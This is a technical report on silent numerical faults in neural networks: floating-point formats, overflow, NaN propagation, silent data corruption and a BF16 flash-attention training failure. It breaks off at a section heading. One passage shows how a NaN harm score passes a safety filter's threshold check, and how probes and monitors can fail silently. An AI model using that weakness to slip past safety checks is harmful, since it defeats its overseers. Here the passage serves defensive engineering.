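# Silent numerical faults in neural network training and inference as a safety problem

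## What is a silent numerical fault?

A silent numerical fault is an error in a neural network's arithmetic that changes the network's results without stopping the program or producing an error message. The network computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using numbers from the input and the network's weights, which a training procedure adjusts little by little until the outputs improve. When a fault occurs, the program uses the wrong number in the next operation as if it were right.

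Silent numerical faults have three sources. A defective chip can return the wrong result for a multiplication. Faulty software can make a working chip run the wrong calculation. The number format, which is how a computer represents a number in a fixed number of bits, can be too coarse for the values it stores. Engineers can replace a chip or fix a bug, but every format is too coarse for some values, so this section covers formats first.

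### How a computer stores a number

Floating-point numbers are scientific notation in base two. The computer divides the available bits into a sign, an exponent, which gives the power of two, and a mantissa, which gives the digits after a leading 1:

$$\text{value} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}} \times 1.\text{mantissa}$$

A white paper from the chip maker NVIDIA on the arithmetic of its processors uses −192 as an example. This number equals $-1 \times 2^{7} \times 1.5$. The sign bit stores the minus sign, the exponent field stores the 7 plus a fixed offset that keeps the field from being negative, and the mantissa stores the .5. The 1 before the point is not stored because it is the same for every ordinary number.

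Exponent bits determine a format's range and mantissa bits determine its precision, and a 16-bit or 8-bit format has too few bits to provide plenty of both. The table gives the formats that matter most for neural networks. Its 16-bit and 32-bit figures come from *Half Precision Arithmetic: fp16 Versus bfloat16* (Higham, 2018). *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defined the two 8-bit variants, whose names give their numbers of exponent (E) and mantissa (M) bits.

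| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00006 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | about 0.00006 | 0.25 |
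| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | about 0.016 | 0.125 |

Most formats can also represent some values below the smallest normal one. These are called subnormals, and they are less precise the smaller they are. The smallest in FP16 is $2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006. Smaller results become zero, which engineers call underflow.

FP16 and BF16 take up the same space, but BF16 has the range of FP32 and only about three significant decimal digits. In all of these formats, the gap between consecutive numbers doubles at each power of two. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020) gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive BF16 numbers. A BF16 calculation whose true answer is 65,800 therefore has to return either 65,536 or 66,048.

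### Where correct arithmetic gives wrong answers

In BF16, 256 + 1 gives 256. Representable values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 257 has to be rounded. The usual rule rounds to the nearest value and breaks ties by choosing the one whose last bit is zero. Since 257 is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, it is rounded to 256. The difference between the exact result and the stored one, here 1, is the rounding error. A BF16 counter that repeatedly adds 1 therefore stops increasing when it reaches 256.

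Higham's 2018 post makes the same point with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. A reader who reran the experiment in BF16 found that the sum stopped changing at 5.0625 after 65 terms, because each new term was less than half the gap between neighboring BF16 values at that size. The exact sum of those 65 terms is about 4.76, so the BF16 result is about 6 percent too high. The sum stalls after 513 terms in FP16 and after about two million in FP32.

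Overflow is the opposite problem. In FP16, 60,000 and 10,000 are both exact, but their sum exceeds the largest finite value, 65,504, and comes out as Inf, the special value for "infinity". If a later operation subtracts one Inf from another, the answer is undefined and comes out as NaN, "not a number". Both results follow the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

FP8 handles overflow less uniformly. The E4M3 variant has no Inf, and Micikevicius and colleagues proposed that values beyond its range saturate at 448. An industry specification permits either saturation or NaN. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) compared implementations and found that an input of 1,000 becomes 448 under one maker's convention and NaN under another's. The 448 is harder to spot as an error because it looks like any other number.

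Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In BF16, adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256 each time. Adding from right to left gives 1 + 1 = 2 and then 256 + 2 = 258, the exact answer. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result. NVIDIA gives a similar example in FP32, where the two orders differ only in the last bit, and notes that both results comply with the standard.

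Programs do not always add numbers in the same order. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most neural network computation, splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines the partial sums. How it splits the sum can depend on the model of chip, the software library and the number of inputs the chip processes together (the batch size). Two correct runs of the same calculation can therefore round differently and give different results.

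### One step of training

Training a language model means repeating the same step many times. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model whose first stage of training took 720,750 steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model runs a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), through many layers of matrix multiplications. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of many small products, and each sum can overflow or build up a large rounding error. Exponentials are even riskier. The attention operation, which determines how much each earlier token counts, raises $e$ to the power of a score, and $e^{12}$ is already about 163,000, well above the largest number FP16 can represent. Careful software first subtracts the largest score from every score, so that no exponential exceeds 1.

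The forward pass ends with a prediction of each next token. The loss measures how poor that prediction was, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. In FP16, a probability below about one in thirty million rounds to zero, and the loss becomes infinite because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A backward pass then computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradients tend to be tiny, so underflow is the main danger in this step. Finally, the optimizer moves every weight a short way against its gradient. Large runs spread the batch over many chips and average their gradients, so an error on one chip can reach the weights on all of them. An error in a single forward pass would affect only that batch if it left the weights unchanged, but once it alters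 them, every later step starts from the altered values.

### Mixed precision

Developers train large models partly in formats smaller than FP32 because these are faster and take less memory, but using smaller formats for everything doesn't work. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) describes the compromise that current practice still builds on. The forward and backward passes run in FP16, but the computer also keeps an FP32 copy of all the weights, called the master weights. Each step updates the master weights and makes a new FP16 copy from them. Long sums also accumulate in FP32.

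The FP32 master copy is needed because small weight updates can be lost to rounding, as in the 256 + 1 example. Suppose a weight equals 1 and each update adds 0.001. The next BF16 value above 1 is 1.0078, so each update rounds away. After a thousand updates the weight is still 1 in BF16, while in FP32 it has reached 2. Narang and colleagues found that about 5 percent of the gradient values in a Mandarin speech recognizer were too small for FP16. When they applied updates directly to FP16 weights, the model lost 80 percent of its accuracy relative to the FP32 version, but with the master copy it matched that version's accuracy.

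Their other safeguard is loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient and keeps small ones from underflowing, then divides the gradients by the same constant before the update. An object detector that diverged without scaling trained normally with a factor of only 8. If the factor is too large, the gradients overflow, and an Inf or NaN that gets into the weights permanently corrupts them. Software therefore checks for these values before each update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which the factor starts at a value such as $2^{15}$. If the program finds an Inf or NaN, it skips the step and lowers the factor. After enough steps without one, it raises the factor again.

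Much of BF16's appeal is that it has the same range as FP32 and doesn't need loss scaling, but it needs the master copy more than FP16 does. Formats have continued to shrink. The recipe in *Dory1.0-4B* uses 4-bit inputs for most matrix multiplications. The 4-bit format has fifteen distinct values, which are scaled to fit each small block of numbers by a factor the block shares. The recipe still keeps the weights in BF16 and the master weights and optimizer state in FP32. It gave a speed-up of about 20 percent over BF16.

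### One step of generation

When a trained model generates text, it runs only the forward pass, which produces logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program either samples a token according to them or takes the one with the highest score (greedy decoding). The program then appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

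The sums inside the layers can fail during generation just as they do in training. Unlike training, generation ends by using continuous scores, called logits, to choose a single token. Near 20, BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.00 and 20.05 both round to 20.00, and an incidental rule such as list order breaks the tie. Usually the top two logits are far enough apart that small errors don't change the choice. When they are close, an error in the third digit can change which token is chosen, and every later token may then differ too, because each one depends on those before it.

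### Three sources

A silent numerical fault caused by hardware is called silent data corruption (SDC). *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a hardware fault that yields an incorrect result without an exception or error signal. Latent flaws in the silicon, ageing circuits and overly aggressive voltage settings can cause it. The harm done by a single wrong bit depends on which field of the number it is in. In BF16, flipping the last mantissa bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the first exponent bit changes it to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

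Software can cause silent faults even when the chip works correctly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied a tool that rewrites models built in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, into faster code. Of 296 issues that the PyTorch team marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 concerned compiled models that gave wrong outputs with no exception, crash or warning, almost exactly as many as concerned compiler crashes. One such silent bug kept a training run of the OLMo language model from converging. Silent bugs also occur in the libraries that spread training over many chips. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 known silent bugs in two NVIDIA libraries, including some in which operations received outdated or wrongly scaled inputs, and found three new ones.

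The best-documented case of a fault caused by the number format is in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025). A small GPT-2 model, trained in BF16 with a popular memory-saving version of attention, runs normally for several thousand steps and then its loss explodes. Computing a single intermediate matrix in FP32 fixes the problem. The chips worked properly and the code implemented its formulas correctly. One could still call the choice of format a software mistake, so the line between format faults and software faults is not sharp.

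The definition is broad enough to include the small rounding errors introduced by nearly every operation in a working neural network. Almost all of these errors have no significant effect, and this report is concerned with the ones that do.

### What "silent" excludes

Silent faults differ from both crashes and detected errors. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in training, contrasts silent corruption with fail-stop errors, which halt the run. Fail-stop errors waste time and money, but they are obvious. Detected errors include flipped bits that memory with error-correcting codes can detect and then repair or report.

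The same numerical error can be detected or silent, depending on whether a check catches it. An overflow in FP16 gradients is detected if the loss-scaling check runs and discards the step, but without that check it silently enters the weights. NVIDIA GPUs have no status flag for overflow, so software has to check for it. However, *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) judges it infeasible to define a universal test for silent software bugs, because a test needs a known right answer, and nobody has one for most intermediate values in a network.

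### Three outcomes

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) describes three possible outcomes of a numerical disturbance during generation. These categories apply equally well to faults caused by defective chips and by faulty software.

Most often the disturbance is harmless because it shifts the internal values without changing any decision. In Khatri's experiments, running the same prompts through Gemma-3-4B in BF16 with a different batch size shifted its internal values by about half a percent, slightly more than converting from FP32 to BF16 did. Changes in batch size and format altered fewer than one in a thousand verdicts from small classifiers applied to the internal values of Gemma and two other models at the end of the prompt.

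The disturbance can also change a decision. Across the three models, the same kind of change in batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1 percent of inputs. In the last case, the format cannot represent the values at all. Gemma-3-4B in FP16 produces internal values above 65,504, the format's maximum, and every logit that Khatri recorded from it was NaN.

The last outcome is drastic but easy to recognize from the numbers. A changed decision is harder to catch because the output is fluent text that the model might have produced without the fault. In training, a fault that seems harmless may later prove otherwise. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) notes that hardware faults may behave like benign noise or may corrupt gradients badly enough to stall or derail a run, and a single step does not always show which.

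### Why this is a safety question

The simplest reason silent numerical faults are a safety problem is that a model with wrong arithmetic may behave wrongly. Whatever makes a model refuse a dangerous request is stored in the same weights as its grammar and passes through the same matrix multiplications, so it has no separate protection from faults. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn as faulty with models trained on healthy machines. Most of the individual errors were small, but the faulty machines could lead a model to settle on different weights. Different weights do not necessarily make a model behave worse, and only testing its behavior can show whether they have.

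Such a test also has a weakness, because the computation it covers may not be the one users get. Developers can evaluate a model in BF16 and then serve it with its weights stored in fewer bits, on different chips and in batches whose size varies with traffic. The same problem affects safety monitors such as activation probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal values for signs of deception or misuse. Khatri points out that developers typically train a probe under one configuration and then run it under whichever one the serving system uses. A mismatch can arise even within training. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in which an FP8 version of the model generates the text and a BF16 version learns from it.

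Silent numerical faults also make it harder to identify why a model behaves oddly. The cause may be its training data, an objective it has picked up that its developers did not intend, or an arithmetic error, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the transcript alone. The loss explosion that Qiu and Yao explained had been in public bug reports for over two years. Developers could reproduce it and had workarounds, but did not know why it happened. If a model appears misaligned, engineers might dismiss a real warning sign as a glitch, or mistake the effect of a rounding error for intent. This concern is inferred from how these systems work and is supported by much less measurement than the numerical effects themselves.

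## Why can a NaN or an overflow pass without an alarm?

Hardware does not stop when it produces an Inf or a NaN, even though these should be the easiest numerical faults to catch, because the weights, gradients and outputs of a healthy network contain neither. On an ordinary processor (CPU), an overflow by default only sets a status flag and the program continues, according to IBM's *Detecting and trapping floating-point exceptions*. NVIDIA GPUs have no such flag, and programmers cannot set them to interrupt the program either. The forum post *CUDA Math Library* reports that computing $e$ to the power 1,073,741,824 raises an overflow exception in the C programming language but returns Inf in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

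A NaN on a GPU is stored like any other value, and often no code checks for it. *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* (2023) presents a tool that checks for such values from outside the program. A study of 115 GPU programs with this tool found 22 unhandled exceptions, including NaN, Inf and division by zero.

### Where Inf and NaN come from

Softmax is usually protected against overflow by subtracting the largest score from every score, but this step can itself produce a NaN. If the largest score has already overflowed to Inf, subtracting it from itself gives Inf − Inf, which is undefined. *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)*, the note accompanying a change to PyTorch's code, has an example with four FP16 scores, three of them equal to 1. When the other score is 65,504, the largest finite FP16 value, softmax correctly gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0. When it is Inf, all four weights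 are NaN.

Masks can cause the same failure. Software keeps a token from attending to certain positions by adding −Inf to their scores, which makes their exponentials zero. If the mask covers every position, as it can for a row that is only padding, the largest score is itself −Inf and the subtraction is again undefined. It is easy to mask every position by mistake, because two of PyTorch's attention functions use opposite conventions. "True" marks a position to attend to in one and a position to ignore in the other, as PyTorch's documentation warns. If a text has no padding, a mask written for the second function contains no "True", so the first function would mask every position. Some programmers avoid the NaN by using −1,000,000 instead of −Inf. In a fully masked row of four positions, softmax then returns a weight of 0.25 for each. Those weights are finite, but they spread the token's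 attention evenly over positions it was supposed to ignore.

Normalization layers, which keep activations at a steady scale by dividing them by their standard deviation or a similar average, can produce Inf or NaN in FP16. If the activations differ from their mean by only 0.0001, their variance is 0.00000001, which rounds to zero. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.00000001 also rounds to zero. The layer then divides each activation's difference from the mean by zero, which gives Inf if the difference is 0.0001 and NaN if it is zero.

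Large activations can also make a normalization layer output zeros without producing a NaN. The square of 256 is 65,536, which is too large for FP16, so a single activation of 256 can make the average of the squares infinite. Any finite number divided by Inf is zero, so the layer's output becomes zero and a check for NaN doesn't detect the fault. In a forum post, *TensorRT produce all zero output for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B*, a user reported that a model that turns text into vectors returned only zeros after conversion to a faster form. The user suspected an FP16 overflow in the normalization layers.

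Some models have activations too large for FP16. Unsloth's *Gemma 3*, a guide from a company that makes training software, explains that Gemma 3's activations and gradients become infinite on older GPUs such as the T4 and V100, which have fast circuits for FP16 but none for BF16. Unsloth's fix keeps the values between operations in BF16, uses FP16 only for matrix multiplications and runs normalization in FP32. Gemma 4 has a similar problem with images. Bluear7878 (2026), in *Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler*, reports that the software multiplies image features by the square root of the layer's width, which pushes some of them past FP16's maximum of 65,504. The resulting Inf turns into NaN in the language model's logits.

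### How one NaN spreads

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum over a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

Suppose the rows of $A$ are tokens and $B$ holds the weights. A single NaN in row $i$ of $A$ enters every sum for that row, so the token's entire output is NaN. A NaN in the weights is worse, because it makes one column of the output NaN for every token.

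Attention then carries the NaN from one token to others, since each token's output is a weighted sum over many positions. A weight of zero does not stop this because 0 × NaN is NaN. In a plain implementation that multiplies all positions, including the masked ones, a NaN can reach tokens that are not allowed to attend to it.

The backward pass has the same problem. In the forum thread *Masked Query Gradient Flow to Keys and Values*, a user masked one row completely and left that row out of the loss. The gradients still contained NaN because the calculation multiplied the row's zero gradient by its NaN attention weights.

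In a large training run, gradient averaging spreads a NaN from one worker to all the others, because any average that includes a NaN is NaN. By contrast, averaging over $N$ workers divides a finite error in one worker's weight gradient by $N$, as *LLM-PRISM* points out. Common optimizers also keep a running average of past gradients, and a NaN that enters this average stays there.

A reply in the forum thread *Divide by zero handling* recommends checking the results only occasionally, on the grounds that an exceptional value propagates until the final results are NaN. The reply names one exception, which is code that uses the functions fmin and fmax. These return the smaller or larger of two values, but if one is NaN they return the other. A program that uses them to limit a score to the range from 0 to 1 can therefore turn a NaN into an ordinary 0.

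### How software loses the signal

Training and serving software contains other steps that remove a NaN or continue despite it, usually for good reasons. The change to PyTorch described above made attention return zeros for fully masked rows, after years of user complaints about NaN. For speed, the new code replaces every NaN in the softmax result with zero, without checking whether a mask caused it. According to the note, this can silently remove other NaNs only if the scores already contain an Inf or a NaN. The note also includes a slower version that would tell the cases apart. An overflowed score is an Inf, so under the faster version the affected token would receive nothing from that attention operation, and the rest of the network would continue with finite numbers.

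Loss scaling can hide a fault because it makes skipped steps routine. According to PyTorch's *grad scaler*, the best scale factor is the largest one that doesn't cause overflow. The program finds it by trial and skips the update when the gradients overflow, so steps are skipped even in a run with no faults. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision examples* (2026) puts the normal rate at one skipped step every several hundred. At one in 500, a run of 700,000 steps would skip 1,400 updates with nothing wrong, and a few more from a defective chip would not stand out. If a model has several optimizers, each one's step is skipped or applied separately, so some weights can be updated while others stay unchanged.

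Skipping bad updates works as long as they are rare. *LLM-PRISM* trained small GPT-2 models with simulated chip defects. The loss jumped and then returned to normal when the defect was seldom active, but when it was often active, the program kept halving the scale factor and skipping updates until learning had practically stopped. Fifteen bad steps in a row reduce a scale factor of $2^{15}$ to 1, which leaves small gradients with no protection from underflow. The program keeps running, so an operator has to watch the scale factor or the share of skipped steps to notice.

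During generation, whether Inf or NaN raises an error depends on how the program picks tokens. PyTorch's random sampling raises one if the probabilities contain either value. als-991011 reported that error from a Qwen2-VL model in FP16 in *when i use torch.float16,i face this problem*. Greedy decoding has no such check. A typical search for the highest score starts at token 0 and moves on only when it finds a higher score. Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so if all the scores are NaN, the search returns token 0. Some implementations instead treat NaN as the largest value and return the first one, which is also token 0.

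In Qwen's vocabulary, token 0 is an exclamation mark. Another user in the same thread got output such as "!". In *RuntimeError*, VMoorjani turned off random sampling, which removed the sampling error, but the model then wrote a string of exclamation marks with a few stray letters. A busy server in the same state can look healthy. In the forum post *Nemotron Nano Omni on Thor?*, a user describes a model that generated 43 empty tokens a second. The log-probabilities were NaN, but the user saw this only after asking the server to return them.

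These are individual user reports, and most do not establish the cause. In September 2026, Khatri systematically documented one case, the NaN logits of Gemma-3-4B in FP16 mentioned earlier. Users had first reported this model's overflow in March 2025. At each recorded position, Khatri stored the logits and the internal values after four of the model's 34 blocks. The values after block 3 were finite, but those after blocks 17, 26 and 34 were NaN, as were the logits, for all three datasets and all three batch sizes. Overall, 80 percent of the stored tensors (arrays of numbers) were NaN.

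Greedy decoding still produced its 20 tokens per prompt. From the first generated token onward, even the finite values were meaningless, because they described text the program had chosen from NaN scores. Khatri excluded all comparisons with this configuration from the results and recommends that software detect such a failure and stop.

### A guard that lets NaN through

The rule that no comparison with NaN is true can also disable a safety filter. Suppose a classifier gives each request a harm score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks any request that scores above 0.8. If an overflow inside the classifier makes the score NaN, the comparison "NaN > 0.8" is false, so the program doesn't block the request.

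Reversing the condition fixes this. If the program allows a request only when its score is at most 0.8, a NaN fails the test and the program blocks the request, which engineers call failing closed. The reversed rule still lets −Inf through, because −Inf is less than 0.8, so a safer rule also requires the score to be at least 0.

| Rule | 0.95 | NaN | Inf | −Inf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if score > 0.8 | blocked | **allowed** | blocked | **allowed** |
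| Allow only if score ≤ 0.8 | blocked | blocked | blocked | **allowed** |
| Allow only if 0 ≤ score ≤ 0.8 | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The test also has to come before any step that could remove the NaN. If earlier code has replaced NaN with zero, all three rules allow the request, because zero is the best possible score. Taking a maximum is also risky, for example when a filter scores a long document in pieces and keeps the highest score. In Python, the maximum of 0.2, NaN and 0.9 is 0.9, but the maximum of NaN, 0.2 and 0.9 is NaN, because neither later number counts as greater than NaN. Under the first rule in the table, a NaN at the start of the document would therefore hide a piece that scored 0.9. Common C compilers also have a "fast math" option that lets them assume NaN never occurs, so they may turn the safe condition back into the unsafe one.

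This filter is a constructed example that follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, not a known incident. An alarm that stops training when the loss exceeds a limit has the same flaw, because checking whether NaN is greater than any number returns false.

### When a matrix is too large to index

The whole numbers that a program uses to count the entries of an array and find their positions in memory can also overflow, but they don't produce Inf. A 32-bit whole number can distinguish $2^{32}$ positions, about 4.3 billion. If a program counts past the last one, the count starts again at zero, and the program reads a valid number from the wrong place.

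*Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (Niimi, 2026) reports errors of this kind in MPS, the part of PyTorch that runs on the graphics processors in Apple computers. They occur in batched matrix multiplication, which attention uses to multiply many pairs of matrices in one call. With 32 attention heads and texts of 4,096 tokens, a batch of nine texts produces more than $2^{32}$ attention scores. Under an older version of Apple's operating system, PyTorch stopped with an error at this size. After an upgrade, the same operation ran to completion and returned wrong values.

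Niimi ran the operation at sizes around $2^{31}$ and $2^{32}$ entries, varied the number format, the shape of the matrices and their layout in memory, and compared each result with a 64-bit calculation on the CPU. Of 1,596 runs on PyTorch 2.14.0, 1,285 were correct, 214 raised an error and 97 were silently wrong. Niimi also ran a smaller set of tests on ten earlier releases, back to 2.4.1, and found silent failures in every one. Over all 11 releases, 481 of 5,252 runs returned wrong values or zeros without an error. Because Niimi placed the tests close to the limits, these shares are a poor guide to how often ordinary users run into the problem.

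The errors were far larger than rounding errors, often exceeding the largest correct value in the matrix, but none of the wrong results contained a NaN or an Inf. Niimi traced the wrong numbers by filling the inputs with codes for their own positions. In one type of failure, the program had returned to the beginning of the array and used the first matrix's data to compute the 65,537th. In the other, it had treated a transposed matrix (one with its rows and columns swapped) as if it were not transposed, and every matrix in the batch came out wrong. Apple's code is closed, so the match between the wrong values and a 32-bit index is strong evidence about the cause but not proof.

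Increasing the problem size could turn an error message into a silent failure. In one layout, a batch of 65,535 matrices gave the right answer, 65,536 raised an error, and 65,537 gave wrong values throughout. In 20 runs, the forward pass was correct but the gradients were wrong, so a model in training could produce sensible outputs while learning from wrong gradients.

Niimi also tested a public classifier that labels tweets as negative, neutral or positive. In a single batch of 2,048 tweets, the results for the first 1,365 matched the reference exactly and the other 683 were corrupted. The classifier labeled 661 of those 683 tweets neutral. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.3 to 63.9 percent, but among the tweets with corrupted results, the classifier correctly labeled just 1 percent of the negative tweets and 5 percent of the positive ones. When Niimi rearranged the tweets, the errors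 stayed at the same positions in the batch, so they affected different tweets. If a content filter failed in this way and its most common label was "harmless", it could miss most of the harmful content while its average accuracy stayed high.

Running the calculation again would not have exposed the fault. A second Apple computer with a different chip reproduced all 6,156 results, including the wrong values. An NVIDIA GPU gave correct results in all 2,530 comparable runs, but a simpler PyTorch function that lists consecutive numbers also failed silently on that GPU beyond $2^{32}$ entries. Niimi's remedy is a guard that raises an error whenever an array on the Apple processor reaches $2^{32}$ entries. In the recorded runs, this guard would have stopped all 481 silent failures, but also 630 of the 4,095 correct results.

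A NaN check would have passed all of those wrong results, and it can miss defective hardware for the same reason. In some of *LLM-PRISM*'s runs, the simulated defect produced only finite errors, and the loss settled above its normal level without a single NaN. In others, the loss looked normal, but the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run, and models from these runs scored lower on two language tests. Operators have reported similar silent hardware faults in production.

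## How can rounding errors build up until training fails?

Rounding errors also pass a NaN check, and each one is usually too small to matter. A training run makes a vast number of them, however, and their total depends on whether they lean in one direction. If $n$ errors are independent, with a typical size $\sigma$ and an average $b$, their sum has two parts:

$$\text{random part} \approx \sigma\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{bias} = bn$$

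Suppose each rounding is off by about one unit. After a million roundings, errors that are equally likely to go up or down mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1,000 units. If the errors instead average a hundredth of a unit upward, that bias adds 10,000 units.

The usual rule for ties, which rounds them to the nearest even number, exists to prevent such a bias. 苏剑林 (Su Jianlin, 2025) illustrates it with decimals in *Low-Precision Attention May Have Biased Rounding Errors*. Rounding 0.0, 0.1, ..., 0.9 to whole numbers, with 0.5 going up, gives an average error of +0.05, because the other errors cancel and the error from 0.5 remains. Rounding ties to even, so that 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4, removes the bias. Ties are much more common in binary, because if a result has one bit too many, that bit is either 0, and nothing is lost, or 1, which is an exact tie.

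### Tracing an explosion to one term

Qiu and Yao studied a GPT-2 training run that failed because of this kind of bias. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each head uses the layer's input to compute three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It multiplies a token's query by the keys to get scores, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Flash attention does this in blocks to avoid storing the full table of weights.

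Qiu and Yao recorded the order of the training data in a failing run and reused it in every later run, so differences between runs could not come from the data. They then changed one part of the computation at a time and used an early-warning indicator to spot failing versions sooner.

| Change to the BF16 run | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole text at once instead of in blocks | fails |
| Use flash attention only in layer 2 | fails |
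| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | stable |
| Compute the term δ with a different, equivalent formula | stable |
| Compute the attention output O in FP32 | stable |
| Compute O in FP32 only for heads 1, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 | stable |

The term δ is one number per token, which the backward pass needs for the gradients of the attention scores:

$$\delta = \text{rowsum}(dO \circ O)$$

Here $O$ is the attention output and $dO$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $O$. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying matching entries, and "rowsum" adds up each token's row. The forward pass stores $O$ in BF16, and the experiments show that the rounding errors in $O$ cause the failure through their effect on $\delta$.

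### Why the errors do not cancel

Let $\delta_{lp}$ be the value of δ computed from the low-precision BF16 output and $\delta_{hp}$ the value from the high-precision FP32 output. With $P$ for the attention weights, $K$ for the keys and $\alpha$ for a constant that scales the scores, the error in the gradient of the queries is

$$dQ_{hp} - dQ_{lp} = \alpha \, \text{diag}(\delta_{lp} - \delta_{hp}) \, PK$$

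In words, the error for each token is its error in δ times a weighted average of the keys. The model learns a weight matrix $W^Q$ that turns the layer's input $X$ into queries, and the error in the gradient of that matrix is a sum over all tokens $T$:

$$dW^Q_{hp} - dW^Q_{lp} = \alpha \sum_T (\delta_{lp} - \delta_{hp})[T] \; (PK)[T]^\top X[T]$$

Each term is a single number multiplied by a matrix of rank one, meaning that all of its rows are multiples of the same row. Such a matrix can be thought of as a direction in which the weights move. If the directions differed from token to token, the terms would largely cancel even if all the numbers were positive. But Qiu and Yao found that the directions were very similar, both for different tokens and at different training steps. Writing $R$ for the common direction gives

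$$dW^Q_{hp} - dW^Q_{lp} \approx \alpha \, R \sum_T (\delta_{lp} - \delta_{hp})[T]$$

Whether these errors build up depends on the sign of the sum. Qiu and Yao tracked it from step 6,580 to step 6,680, shortly before the failure, and found a consistent positive bias. Successive updates therefore pushed the query weights a little further along $R$ each time, until the weights and activations became abnormally large and the loss exploded.

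### How a tiny number creates the bias

The error in δ is positive when the errors in $O$ have the same sign as the entries of $dO$. For one token that Qiu and Yao examined, both the errors in $O$ and the entries of $dO$ were negative in the positions that contributed most to the error in δ. This does not explain why BF16 made those outputs too negative.

Softmax subtracts the largest score first, so the top weight before normalization is $e^0 = 1$. If two tokens share the largest score, both get a weight of 1, and the program adds their values at full size. In the affected part of the output, most of the values were negative. The sum of two negative BF16 numbers of similar size needs one bit more than the format can hold, so about half of these sums are ties, exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. Rounding ties to the even number would normally send about as many up as down. But the other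 tokens in the row, which have weights close to zero and mostly negative values, add a small negative amount that pushes a tie just past the midpoint, so it rounds away from zero.

In an example from Qiu and Yao, the exact sum is about −4.70399, which lies between the neighboring BF16 values −4.6875 and −4.71875. The two large values alone add up to exactly the midpoint, −4.703125, which would round to −4.6875 under the rule for ties. The small terms add another −0.0009, so the program stores −4.71875 instead, which is too negative by about 0.015. When the extra bit is 0, rounding discards only the small terms, so the error is tiny. If both cases are equally common, the average error is about a quarter of the gap between neighboring values, always away from zero.

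A weight slightly below 1 would usually prevent this bias. Multiplying a value by such a weight produces many more low-order bits, so the amount removed by rounding varies and the upward and downward errors balance again. The bias therefore requires repeated maximum scores, which became more frequent in the failing run before the loss exploded.

苏剑林 considers stochastic rounding the ideal solution. It rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so the average error is zero. Most current matrix-multiplication hardware does not support it.

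### A repair, and doubts about the cause

Qiu and Yao instead changed the number that softmax subtracts. When the largest score in a row occurs more than once, their program subtracts zero if that score is negative and a multiple of it, such as twice the score, if it is positive. This keeps every weight below 1 and, in exact arithmetic, doesn't change the output, because normalization cancels any factor that all the weights share. With this change, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers, and a larger version for 100,000 steps, without an explosion. Subtracting a small fixed constant would not work, because rounding would then shift the weights themselves in a consistent direction.

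The experiments strongly support this explanation for this particular model. Qiu and Yao saw similar directions and repeated maxima in Llama-3.1-8B, but they do not claim that it would fail. 苏剑林, who recognized some of the symptoms from training the language model Kimi K2, doubts that rounding is the whole explanation. In Kimi K2, the problem appeared in layers 2 to 4. The theory does not explain why only certain layers are affected, or why one optimizer is more prone to the problem than another.

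苏剑林 also questions whether the bias causes the failure or results from it. The bias requires attention to concentrate on a few tokens, but in a small model that was training normally, the top token received less than 20 percent of the attention on average. A model with such concentrated attention may already be failing for another reason, and the repair might then only suppress the symptoms.

### A second leak in attention

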